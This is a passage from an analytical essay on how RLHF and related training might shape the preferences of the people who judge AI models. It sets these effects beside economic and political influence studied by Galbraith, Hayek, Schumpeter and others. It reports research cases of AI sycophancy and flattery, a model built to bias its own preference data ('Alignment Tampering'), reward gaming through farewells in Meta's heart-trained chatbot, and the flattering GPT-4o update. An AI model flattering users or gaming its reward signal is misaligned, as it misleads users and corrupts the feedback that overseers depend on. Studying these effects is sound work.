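Suppose every rater compares two replies, one that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it, and chooses the agreeing reply 55 per cent of the time. The agreeing reply then scores 0.2 higher, however many raters there are. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply and $\beta = 0.1$, the model that maximises the objective agrees with the mistake 88 per cent of the time.

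Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that gentle optimization makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and less often if they score lower. Under their assumptions, which kind scores higher depends on which kind raters favour, measured in log-odds, when they compare one of each. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make the model agree more often even if correcting replies score higher on average.

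They then measured how often reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so more optimization made the model more truthful on most of the prompts.

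Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because she may hold the mistaken belief herself. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, it favours paid raters, who often judge replies to strangers' questions, over a chatbot's users, who judge replies to their own.

Working conditions could give raters another shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer different replies, perhaps more intensely comforting ones. This effect would fade in a large dataset if strain varied at random from person to person, but not if one employer gives everybody the same distressing tasks and quotas. Shared conditions also make raters less independent. By the standard formula, 1,000 raters whose judgments correlate at 0.05 provide about as much information as 20 independent raters.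 But the paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot replies.

Pooling ratings can protect raters from being targeted individually, but the model can still flatter them all, because flattery doesn't require it to change anyone.

### Reward models for one person

The averaging argument would fail if developers fitted a separate reward model to each user, because $N$ would be one. The evidence so far suggests that fitting such models is harder than one might expect.

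Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's reward model into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. In simplified form, user $u$ has weights

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the common part and $\delta_u$ is what sets her apart. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the personal part was worth.

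They tried this on two public datasets that record who made each choice. From Community Alignment, they took 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. The common part predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than an off-the-shelf reward model, which got 64 per cent right. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even for users with more than 250 comparisons, the personal parts did not improve predictions. For new users, a personal part fitted to only five choices made predictions slightly worse. On the other dataset, PRISM, a user's own fitted preferences predicted her choices no better than another user's did.

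Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find personal tastes. They built artificial users with strong, conflicting preferences, and a user's own fitted preferences did 40 points better than another user's. When they planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore find large differences of the kind they planted, but real people may differ in weaker ways, or in ways that this kind of model can't represent.

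Other tests give similar results. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several personalized reward models and finds that swapping fitted settings between users hardly changes which replies the models select. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that leading reward models fall well short on individual preferences and that larger models are not reliably better.

Gârbacea's warning about a system that knows each user's weak points therefore describes more than these reward models can do. But a pooled reward model can still treat users differently, because it scores a reply to a particular prompt, and the prompt may reveal a good deal about the user. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, one shared model learned to use cues in the conversations to treat a vulnerable 2 per cent of simulated users differently.

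### A judge that stands still

Even if the model permanently changes a rater's views, the change has no effect on training until developers next ask for her opinion. In the usual set-up, the reward model stays fixed while the assistant trains against it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta in which one iteration of about 10,000 steps took one to two days on 256 graphics processors. If an annotator changed her mind during that time, the change did not affect that iteration.

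The freeze also removes the incentive for long schemes like Bob's conversion, because a reply gets no credit for higher scores the same raters might give months later. Raters' tastes could still drift from one round to the next as a side effect, but the objective doesn't reward that drift.

Comparing replies weakens the incentive further. If years of chatbot prose have made a rater fond of cheerful answers, that fondness does not help either of two cheerful replies win. A change in her taste affects the scores only if it favors one reply over the other.

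The objection to these arguments is that the raters compare replies the model wrote. Suppose a bakery puts raisins in all its good loaves and in none of its bad ones. Raisin bread will sell best, even among customers who would prefer bread without raisins. If the baker looks only at the sales figures, he will add more raisins.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model that behaves like this bakery. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to respond in two ways when a prompt contained a particular common phrase. About half the time it wrote a good reply that mentioned "AI", and the rest of the time it wrote a poorer reply without the word. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time.

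In 41 per cent of the resulting training pairs, the preferred reply mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in about 0.1 per cent. A survey of human judges gave similar figures, 36 and 1.3 per cent. The reward model fitted to the AI-labelled pairs then scored the reply with "AI" higher in 77 per cent of otherwise similar pairs. During training, the share of replies that mentioned AI rose from 19 to 100 per cent.

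The effect extended beyond one harmless word. Hahm and colleagues ran a simpler test with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and self-preservation. Each time, they sampled up to 16 replies from the model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. All nine biases became more common. In a further test with "AI", the bias did not grow when biased and unbiased replies were about equally good, but even a slight difference in quality raised its rate from 11 to 33 per cent.

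The researchers then collected fresh labels on the trained model's output, added them to the old ones and restarted the training, for five rounds in all. The second and third rounds were no better than the first. By then, nearly every new reply mentioned AI, so both replies in a pair usually did, and the word no longer distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones. The bias grew more slowly in the fourth round and hardly at all in the fifth, though quality also improved more slowly. Three reward models designed to resist such exploitation either failed to stop the bias or lost much of the gain in quality.

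Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. The raters' standards never changed, so the experiment shows that a model can shape the evidence about what people want without changing what they want. Freezing the reward model therefore does not isolate training from the model's own influence. The experiment also complicates the idea that a faster loop favours the optimizer, because repeated labelling eventually slowed the bias.

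### Judges who are not people

When a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, persuasive working does not change the result, and the evaluator has no tastes for the model to change. Shapira and colleagues note that such a check would reward agreement over correctness only if it were badly specified. They also see their results as support for feedback from written rules or other AI models, which might avoid copying raters' biases. As developers shift more training to these methods, less of the loop runs through people whom the model could influence.

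Even where people do the judging, written rules limit their freedom. Han and colleagues describe the usual annotators as experts who follow guidelines set in advance, and Kirk and colleagues found that many projects told raters in detail what counts as a good answer. When raters follow these rules faithfully, their changing tastes affect the result less. The people who wrote the rules have more influence, and they may revise them only occasionally.

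But people are still part of the loop. Meta's 2025 baseline used a helpfulness reward model weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward model weighted at 0.3, both fitted to annotators' comparisons. That is one company's account of one set of experiments, and it can't show how much other leading developers rely on raters, who those raters are or how long they stay. AI developers are generally not very open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates them on what they make public, and their average score was 40 out of 100. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls this a marked fall from the previous year. The index covers much more than human feedback, so a company with a low score may still disclose information about its raters.

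Replacing human raters with an AI judge also removes the protection of pooling many people's judgements. Some of a thousand people's errors cancel out, while a single judge model applies the same flaws to every comparison. If its makers trained it on human preferences, it will share some of the human raters' flaws. In *Alignment Tampering*, GPT-4.1 and the human judges favoured the bundled replies to a similar extent. Hahm and colleagues also selected replies with four outside reward models. Like GPT-4.1, these models preferred replies without the word when the replies were otherwise similar. The bias still grew, because the better replies were the ones that contained the word.

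Training against an AI judge with fixed parameters can exploit the judge's flaws but can't change its preferences. Automatic checks don't depend on preferences at all, but they work best on questions where preferences matter least. For advice about diet, grief or politics, a person still has to judge the answers, write the principles or choose the judge, and using chatbots may influence that person's preferences.

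## The case that markets and politics shape people more widely

A rater who compares two chatbot answers about breakfast learned what a breakfast is from her parents, her school, local shops and a great deal of advertising, long before any developer asked for her opinion. People who hold the third position can accept that training responds to judgments faster than a cereal maker or a council does. But they argue that speed is a poor guide to how much a system changes people, because commerce and politics start earlier, reach nearly everyone and work through much more than persuasion. Economists and political theorists made this argument decades before chatbots existed.

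### Galbraith's dependence effect

John Kenneth Galbraith's "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), attacked the belief that people's wants stay urgent however rich they become. Economists relied on this belief when they treated more production as the main goal of a rich society.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding those goods makes sense if the demons come from outside, but if he bred them himself and feeding them makes them wilder, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith compared economists who praise production for satisfying wants it created to someone applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel the squirrel itself is turning.

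Galbraith described two ways this happens. Wants spread passively when a household buys a new car and the neighbours start to want one, and firms actively create new desires by advertising. He thought that businesses treated manufacturing demand as no less important than manufacturing the product. A later edition puts US advertising at about $110 billion in 1987, though he did not attribute all of it to creating wants. He doubted that people could badly want a new breakfast cereal if its maker had to spend so much to make them want it, whereas a hungry man doesn't need an advert to tell him to eat.

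Galbraith argued that economists could no longer assume that people in a richer society were better off. Suppose a society satisfies 80 of its people's 100 wants, and then grows until it satisfies 120 of 150. Its output has risen by half, but it still satisfies 80% of their wants.

Galbraith's argument does not separate adverts that manufacture preferences from adverts that merely inform shoppers.

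### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from society. He thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he rejected Galbraith's rule that a want is unimportant because it is learned. Nobody felt a need for novels before somebody wrote one, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. If Galbraith's rule were right, literature, music and painting would be worth little.

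This refutes the general rule, but a narrower worry remains. A teacher who gives a pupil a taste for Trollope has less to gain from it than a cereal maker has from a child's new taste for sugar. Hayek anticipated part of this reply when he noted that schools even employ writers to spread a taste for literature, and the writers' gain doesn't make the taste worse. An optimizer's interest in a change is therefore a reason to look at the change more closely, but it doesn't prove that the change did harm.

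Hayek also argued that no single producer can decide what consumers will want. Every producer tries to shape their tastes, but how far it succeeds depends on what the others do and on many other influences. Producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" form one part of the environment in which tastes develop. Consumers still choose among rival producers, and Hayek expected the example of other consumers to outweigh pressure from any single producer. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what people will want.

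The two positions are closer on the facts than they appear, because producers together can change tastes a great deal while each has little control. Competition also affects what they have reason to try. Suppose there are ten cereal makers of equal size, and a campaign costing 30 would convert the country to sweet breakfasts and raise the whole industry's profit by 100. Each firm would receive 10, so none would pay for the campaign alone, whereas a monopolist would. The ten firms instead spend their money on taking customers from one another. Their adverts may still spread the taste for sweet breakfasts, a side effect that no firm planned or can reverse.

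If so, an optimizer is most likely to deliberately create preferences in people when it keeps most of the gain from doing so. A government is closer to that position than a cereal maker is.

### Schumpeter's manufactured will

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the apparent popular will is largely "a manufactured will", which politicians, business interests and idealists create as they compete for power. Earlier democratic theorists had assumed the reverse, that the people hold a definite opinion on each public question and elect representatives to carry it out.

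Schumpeter's explanation rests on feedback. A bridge player concentrates because each mistake hurts her score at once and everyone can see who made it. A lawyer studies his brief carefully for the same reason, but reads the political news without checking it. Few citizens ever learn whether their own opinion on a tariff or a treaty hurt them, so they put little effort into forming it, and organised groups can supply it for them. Schumpeter found that these groups use the same methods as advertisers, including endless repetition, pleasant associations and the omission of awkward facts. Even accurate information can mislead if someone has selected it carefully.

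He thought buyers were harder to fool than voters. Shoemakers may have helped create the desire for shoes, but years of wearing them have taught people what they want from a shoe. A picture of the prettiest girl in the world, he wrote, could not keep up the sales of a bad cigarette for long. Voters lack this protection because they can seldom try out a policy cheaply, and its effects are hard to interpret even afterwards.

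The cigarette is an unfortunate example, because a smoker notices a bad taste the same day but may not notice lung damage for decades. Schumpeter knew that experience can fail in this way, and described how people suffered for generations from unhygienic habits without connecting their illness to its cause. So the protection he describes works for qualities that buyers can detect. The woman with the breakfast cereal would learn from experience that the flakes were stale, but much less about the sugar.

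He also admitted that it is hard to distinguish a genuine will from a manufactured one, since genuine wants also result from past influences, including propaganda. His claim is therefore about how recently and how deliberately someone shaped a want, and there is no uninfluenced preference to compare it with. A later assessment, *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter*, accepts that people's preferences are too messy and too open to manipulation for mass democracy to carry out a common will, but argues that constitutional limits and the power to contest decisions can still give citizens some control over government.

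### Institutions that teach without persuading

In *Endogenous Preferences*, Samuel Bowles (1998) reviewed the evidence that economic institutions change people even without attempts to persuade them, such as adverts and speeches. He identified five ways this could happen.

- A market can frame a decision, so that people choose differently from the same options when a market seems to be offering them.
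- Rewards such as pay can change how competent and self-determined people feel, and so what they enjoy doing.
- Institutions affect who deals with whom and how often, and therefore whether a good reputation or a generous habit pays.
- People's daily tasks influence their values.
- Economic life changes how parents and schools bring up children.

As evidence that tasks shape attitudes, Bowles cites an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, who gave groups of people different tasks for less than four hours. The tasks changed attitudes on subjects that nobody had mentioned, from how to organise a work group to the relation between the individual and society. Bowles also borrows an example from the psychologist Leon Festinger, in which a factory worker becomes a foreman, starts giving orders and quickly adopts other foremen's opinions without anyone having to persuade him.

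Bowles counts any of this as a change in preferences only if the new attitude persists and explains what people do in other situations. If a sugar tax makes the woman buy plain oats, she may only be responding to the price. If she keeps buying them after the government repeals the tax, her taste has probably changed. Much of the influence markets have on behaviour works through prices alone. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek describes how a shortage of tin leads tens of thousands of people to use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. The effect on conduct is enormous, but it doesn't show whether anyone has come to value tin differently.

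Some markets also bind people much more closely than others. A customer and a fruit seller can trade without knowing anything about each other, but an employer sees a worker every day for years and depends on her attitude, because no contract can specify how hard she will work. Bowles concludes that such relationships give people both a motive and the means to change each other's preferences. By the four measures of coupling, a long-term employer is a much tighter optimizer than an advertiser, with more influence and a nearly certain return.

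Bowles says that few of the five effects have empirical support that would convince a determined sceptic, though he finds most of them plausible and consistent with a good deal of evidence. A later experiment fits his account. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Jeffrey Carpenter (2005) found that people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings, and that market competition reduced their regard for others. Such an experiment can show that a market setting changes how people behave within it, but it leaves open whether they carry the change into the rest of their lives, as Bowles's definition requires.

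### Parties that govern

Standard models of elections, like simple models of markets, treat people's preferences as fixed and assume that competitors adapt to them. In *Exogenous Voter Preferences and Parties with State Power* (1981), Patrick Dunleavy and Hugh Ward challenged the election models from within. A party in government can use state power to bring voters' preferences closer to its own position, so it has less need to move towards theirs.

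The tradition they criticised already contained this idea. Ward points out in a later chapter that Anthony Downs, whose 1957 book founded the approach, expected parties to try to change voters' views as well as follow them. Ward writes that later formal theorists mostly lost sight of this, and that many researchers remain sceptical of the evidence that it happens.

A government may be able to change voters' preferences without persuading them, by changing who owns their homes. A family that buys its home from the council acquires an interest in mortgage rates and property values, and may come to prefer the party that protects that interest. If this happened across the country, the governing party would have created preferences that win it votes at the next election.

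Between 1979 and 1992, Britain's Conservative governments sold council houses to their tenants and shares in state companies to the public. In *Preference-shaping*, Rune Stubager (2003) used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once, to test whether these sales had changed voters' attitudes to economic policy. He found little support for preference-shaping theory. The result counts against one of the theory's most natural applications, because the policy was large and gave many people a financial stake. It does not rule out slower effects on the buyers' children, or effects of other policies such as schooling, which give governments much longer to influence people.

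### Influence on people who never signed up

Together, these writers describe influences that reach more widely than any training run does. The woman who wants to eat better encounters them in the following forms.

| Channel | How it acts on her | How far she can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Her parents served the foods they had learned to like | She had no choice |
| Prices | Cheap sugar made sweet cereal the affordable breakfast | Only by paying more |
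| Law | Rules determine what a maker may put in the box and print on it | Hardly at all |
| Schooling | The council chose her school meals | Only if her parents sent her elsewhere or packed a lunch |
| Media | Adverts and programmes showed her what other families ate | Partly |
| Other people | Her colleagues bring pastries to work | At some social cost |

A person can stop using a chatbot more easily than she can stop living in an economy. She also remains an evaluator for longer than many AI raters do, because she buys food every week and can vote for the rest of her life. Changes in her tastes therefore have more time to build up.

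Two qualifications narrow the contrast. Training also affects people who took no part in it, since most people affected by a chatbot's habits never rated an answer. And the channels in the table have no common direction, because the parents, the cereal maker, the health ministry and the colleagues want different things from her, and much of what they teach her serves no optimizer. Most of these channels therefore have a wide influence but tie optimizer and evaluator together only loosely.

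The claim that commerce and politics change people more also requires measuring how much they change them. Television advertising and campaign contact are two of the ways they do this, and researchers have found that both have small effects.

### What television advertising sells

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. Simply comparing places with more and fewer adverts would mislead, because firms advertise where they expect to sell. The researchers instead used differences in advertising that arise by chance from how firms buy airtime. Firms buy as much as 80 per cent of it well in advance, and what they can add later depends on which slots the local stations have left and at what price. Two cities may therefore get different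 amounts of advertising in the same week for reasons unrelated to demand.

For each brand separately, they fitted an equation that in simplified form reads

$$\log Q_{st} = \beta \log(1 + A_{st}) + \alpha \log p_{st} + \gamma_{s} + \gamma_{\text{season}} + \gamma_{\text{month}} + \varepsilon_{st}, \qquad A_{st} = \sum_{k=0}^{52} \delta^{k} a_{s,t-k}$$

Here $Q$ is the quantity that store $s$ sells in week $t$, $p$ is the price, and $A$ is the stock of advertising in the store's area over the past year, with this week's adverts $a$ counted fully and older ones counted less. The $\gamma$ terms remove lasting differences between stores, seasonal patterns and changes that affect the whole country. The full version also includes the prices and advertising of up to three competitors. The main number is the elasticity $\beta$, approximately the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises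 by 1 per cent.

The average elasticity was 0.023 and the median 0.014, and two-thirds of the estimates did not differ statistically from zero. At the average value, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1.6 per cent more. The researchers checked their estimates by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets, where similar shoppers see different adverts. Summaries of earlier studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps partly because journal editors prefer to publish large effects. Older experiments that randomly varied the adverts households received by cable gave an estimate of 0.05 for established products.

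For more than 80 per cent of the brands, the advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned. For about a third, the whole schedule was more profitable than not advertising at all. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may misjudge what their adverts achieve, or may fear for their careers if someone shows that the adverts lose money. This supports the view that commerce ties optimizer and evaluator loosely, because an optimizer that cannot tell whether its adverts work, or would rather not know, responds poorly to its evaluators. Firms that run many A/B tests, or train a model to write their adverts, may do better.

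### What campaigns do to votes

The evidence on elections comes largely from experiments. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments by other researchers with nine of their own, in which the national organisation Working America canvassed voters at their doors in 2015 and 2016. Campaigns contacted voters chosen at random, and the researchers compared their choices with those of voters who were not contacted. For US general elections, Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of letters, phone calls and visits on whom people vote for is zero. Their estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, but it is based on less evidence.

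When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election and the researchers asked for their views soon afterwards, the contact often seemed to have persuaded them. But the effect had faded by election day, and contact close to the election usually had no effect, even immediately. A campaign that tested its message in the spring could easily conclude, wrongly, that the message would win votes.

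Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party loyalty and competing information. Early in the year, a canvasser may be the only person who has told a voter about a candidate's record on pensions. By November, the voter has heard both sides and can follow the party label. The exceptions fit this explanation. Persuasion worked in primaries, where all the candidates share a party, and in votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label. It also worked in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spent heavily on finding voters who would object to them.

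These results count against the idea that campaigns can create almost any popular will they like. They better fit a more modest version of Schumpeter's argument, because persuasion works where voters have the fewest other cues to guide them. But they leave out much of what he had in mind. Kalla and Broockman did not measure the effects of changing a candidate's positions or influencing the news, and their experiments cannot show how an issue got on the ballot.

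Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested whether averaging persuasive adverts with dull ones hides their effect. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 survey experiments on 49 adverts with about 34,000 people. On average, an advert moved opinion of a candidate by roughly 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. The effects were about equally small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in battleground states and elsewhere.

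*The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reports a pollster's objection that such studies are like giving one group a single potato chip and then testing everyone's health. The paper studied much heavier advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning campaign organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, aimed at 2 million voters it considered persuadable in five battleground states. A randomly chosen minority received no adverts from the campaign. The rest saw them 754 times on average, about three times a day.

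The researchers used public voting records, which show whether a person voted but not for whom. The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout (−0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those rated as leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin, and the researchers chose to divide voters this way after seeing some early-voting data.

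The study did not measure vote choice, so it cannot show how many people changed their minds. A Trump supporter who stayed at home may have come to think less of him, or may only have lost enthusiasm. The study does show that a large amount of advertising can leave behaviour almost unchanged. But the control group also saw political adverts from everyone else, because its members lived in the same battleground states during the same presidential campaign.

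### From one more advertisement to a lifetime of them

Each of these studies measures the marginal effect of showing somewhat more or less advertising to people who already see a great deal of it. The third position is a claim about the total effect, the difference between people as they are and as they would have been without any advertising.

Rivals are one reason why the two can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two candidates each run 100 units of advertising and that a candidate's support depends on the log-odds

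$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = 0.1\,\big[\log(1+a) - \log(1+b)\big]$$

where $s$ is her share of the vote, $a$ is her advertising and $b$ is her opponent's. With 100 units each, they split the vote evenly. One more unit from her gains 0.025 of a percentage point, which even an experiment on 2 million people would struggle to detect. If she stopped advertising altogether while her opponent continued, her share would fall to about 39 per cent. If both stopped, it would return to 50. So a study of one more unit would find almost nothing, a study of her whole campaign would find 11 points, and a study of both campaigns together would again find no effect on the result.

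Random assignment solves only part of this problem. Kalla and Broockman note that an opponent cannot target a reply at only the voters who received a leaflet, because he does not know who they are. Such replies therefore cannot have cancelled out the leaflet's effect and produced the zero effect they found. But everyone in the experiment, whether contacted or not, had already been exposed to months of messages from both sides. The experiment measures what one leaflet adds to those messages, and the researchers say that such experiments capture partial effects, not those of the whole system.

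The television estimates have a similar limit. If fifty years of cereal adverts have led the whole country to expect a sweet breakfast, every store's sales are higher. The equation's $\gamma$ terms absorb that increase so that the method can isolate the effect of recent adverts for one brand. The elasticity could also greatly understate the total effect of that recent advertising. With an average brand's $\beta$ of 0.023 and an invented advertising stock of 100, the brand would sell about 11 per cent more than it would with no advertising. Few brands in the data stop advertising everywhere for a year, so this figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers assumed.

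Measuring the total effect of advertising directly would require a group of people who grew up in the same country, with the same schools and shops, but without the adverts. No such group exists, because even a family without a television has neighbours, classmates and colleagues who watch one, and Galbraith and Hayek both thought people learn many of their wants from one another.

So small marginal effects neither refute nor support the claim that commerce and politics shape people profoundly. If a large effect is taken to show that adverts are powerful, and a small one that people are already saturated with them, no result can count against the claim. A testable version must specify in advance where an effect should appear. Preference-shaping theory included such a prediction for council-house buyers, and it mostly failed.

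The evidence that persuasion fades is also harder to dismiss. Small effects add up to a large one only if they last. Suppose a person sees an advert every week, and each showing moves her by 0.1 of a point. If half of the effect disappears between showings, the total never exceeds 0.2 of a point. If only 2 per cent disappears, it approaches 5 points. Kalla and Broockman's findings on early campaign contact look more like the first case, at least for the choice between two parties' candidates. Tastes that children acquire at the breakfast table may be closer to the second, but none of these experiments measured them.

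Bowles thinks that deliberate attempts to change people's preferences, such as advertising and political indoctrination, are undoubtedly important, but that other influences look at least as powerful wherever researchers have studied both. A person's work, upbringing and everyday dealings with other people may have shaped her more than anyone who was trying to. If he is right, the third position is a stronger claim about institutions than about advertisers and campaigners, who are the optimizers in the original comparison.

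The difference between marginal and total effects also matters when comparing markets and politics with AI. An experiment that measures how far one chatbot conversation moves people should be compared with an experiment on one advert or one doorstep visit. Comparing it with a lifetime of shopping would make the chatbot's effect look unfairly small. Because chatbots are new, researchers can still study adults whose tastes formed before they ever used one, and people who rarely use one now, so some comparisons that are no longer possible for television are still possible for chatbots.

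## Chatbots trained on their own users' reactions

Turnover among paid raters limits how far a model can shape its own judges, but that limit mostly disappears when the judges are the model's users. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and taps a heart under the replies she likes has had months to get used to its manner and will probably return tomorrow. The turnover objection therefore weakens as developers train more on such reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, describes human feedback as still central to the later stages of training and notes that most preference data capture what people like in the short term. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they began using users' reactions in training.

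### Training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely linked to users coming back, so Meta chose its signal with users' return in mind. When a new user's share of replies marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5 per cent. These figures don't show that giving hearts makes people return, since people who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely to do both.

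The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. A tenth of the examples had one, which is a hundred times the rate in real traffic. At the natural rate, those 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million messages. The reward model therefore learned about approval from rare, atypical moments when users reacted. Hearts cluster in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly.

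The reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 per cent of the time. It did even better at comparing whole models. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. A developer can use such a score to estimate how users will react to a new version before any of them see it. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well may become less reliable once a developer trains a model to raise it.

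The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the heart score received.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
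| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live test randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The aggressive version's gain is clear, but the moderate version's is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages. That calculation treats every message as independent, although one user may leave many hearts. The average heart score had risen by 18 and 33 per cent, in both cases more than the live rate rose. Some exploitation of the reward model could explain this gap, but so could differences between the test prompts and live conversations.

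The trained versions sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, sometimes adding "Sending Love". Training reinforced these farewells because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get a heart, since people tend to react at the end of a conversation. In one example, the aggressive version answered several gibberish messages with repeated farewells.

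Meta had chosen hearts because they were linked with loyalty, but training on them produced a chatbot that ended conversations early. A system trained to keep people talking would be unlikely to have learned this. The chatbot gained hearts from its farewells by exploiting the timing of people's reactions, which didn't require anyone's taste to change. However, the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a chatbot has more opportunity to influence people than when it answers a factual question.

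In this loop, returning users judge the chatbot, but no reward model is fitted to each of them. The reward model's input includes up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply, but not the user's identity. Pooling still dilutes any one user's heart reactions, but everyone in this pool uses the product they are rating. If a year of cheerful replies makes most of them fonder of cheerfulness, the next round of data will contain that shift, however large the pool is.

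A chatbot can also affect how many of its users return to judge it, whereas the developer or a contractor largely determines how many paid raters return. By the earlier turnover formula, raising the return rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the long-run shift that the pool brings to each round from $4a$ to $9a$. Han and colleagues did not measure whether their users' tastes changed, so $a$ could be close to zero.

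### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of a much more popular product, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and others involved memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

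A small change in the rewards' weights can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a frank reply half a point above a flattering one, while the reward from users' ratings scores the flattering reply one point higher. The frank reply leads by 0.05 when ratings carry 30 per cent of the weight, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 when they carry 40 per cent. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply and $\beta = 0.1$, the model that maximizes the training objective flatters 38 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

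Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in A/B tests and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge its behaviour, said that something felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the model. A week later, it said this had been the wrong decision.

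Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays a blunter account from the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on the immediate reactions of ChatGPT's users. If users like flattery, their ratings will reward it, and they will also prefer the more flattering model in an A/B test, so the training will seem to have worked. The expert testers were a better check because they judged the model by a different standard.

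OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It monitored early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

### Approval and complaints

The GPT‑4o episode is the best public evidence from a deployed product for the view that training is the tighter loop. OpenAI gave users' approval more influence, and within a single update the model became noticeably more agreeable. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation does not isolate the effect of the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may already have learned from them.

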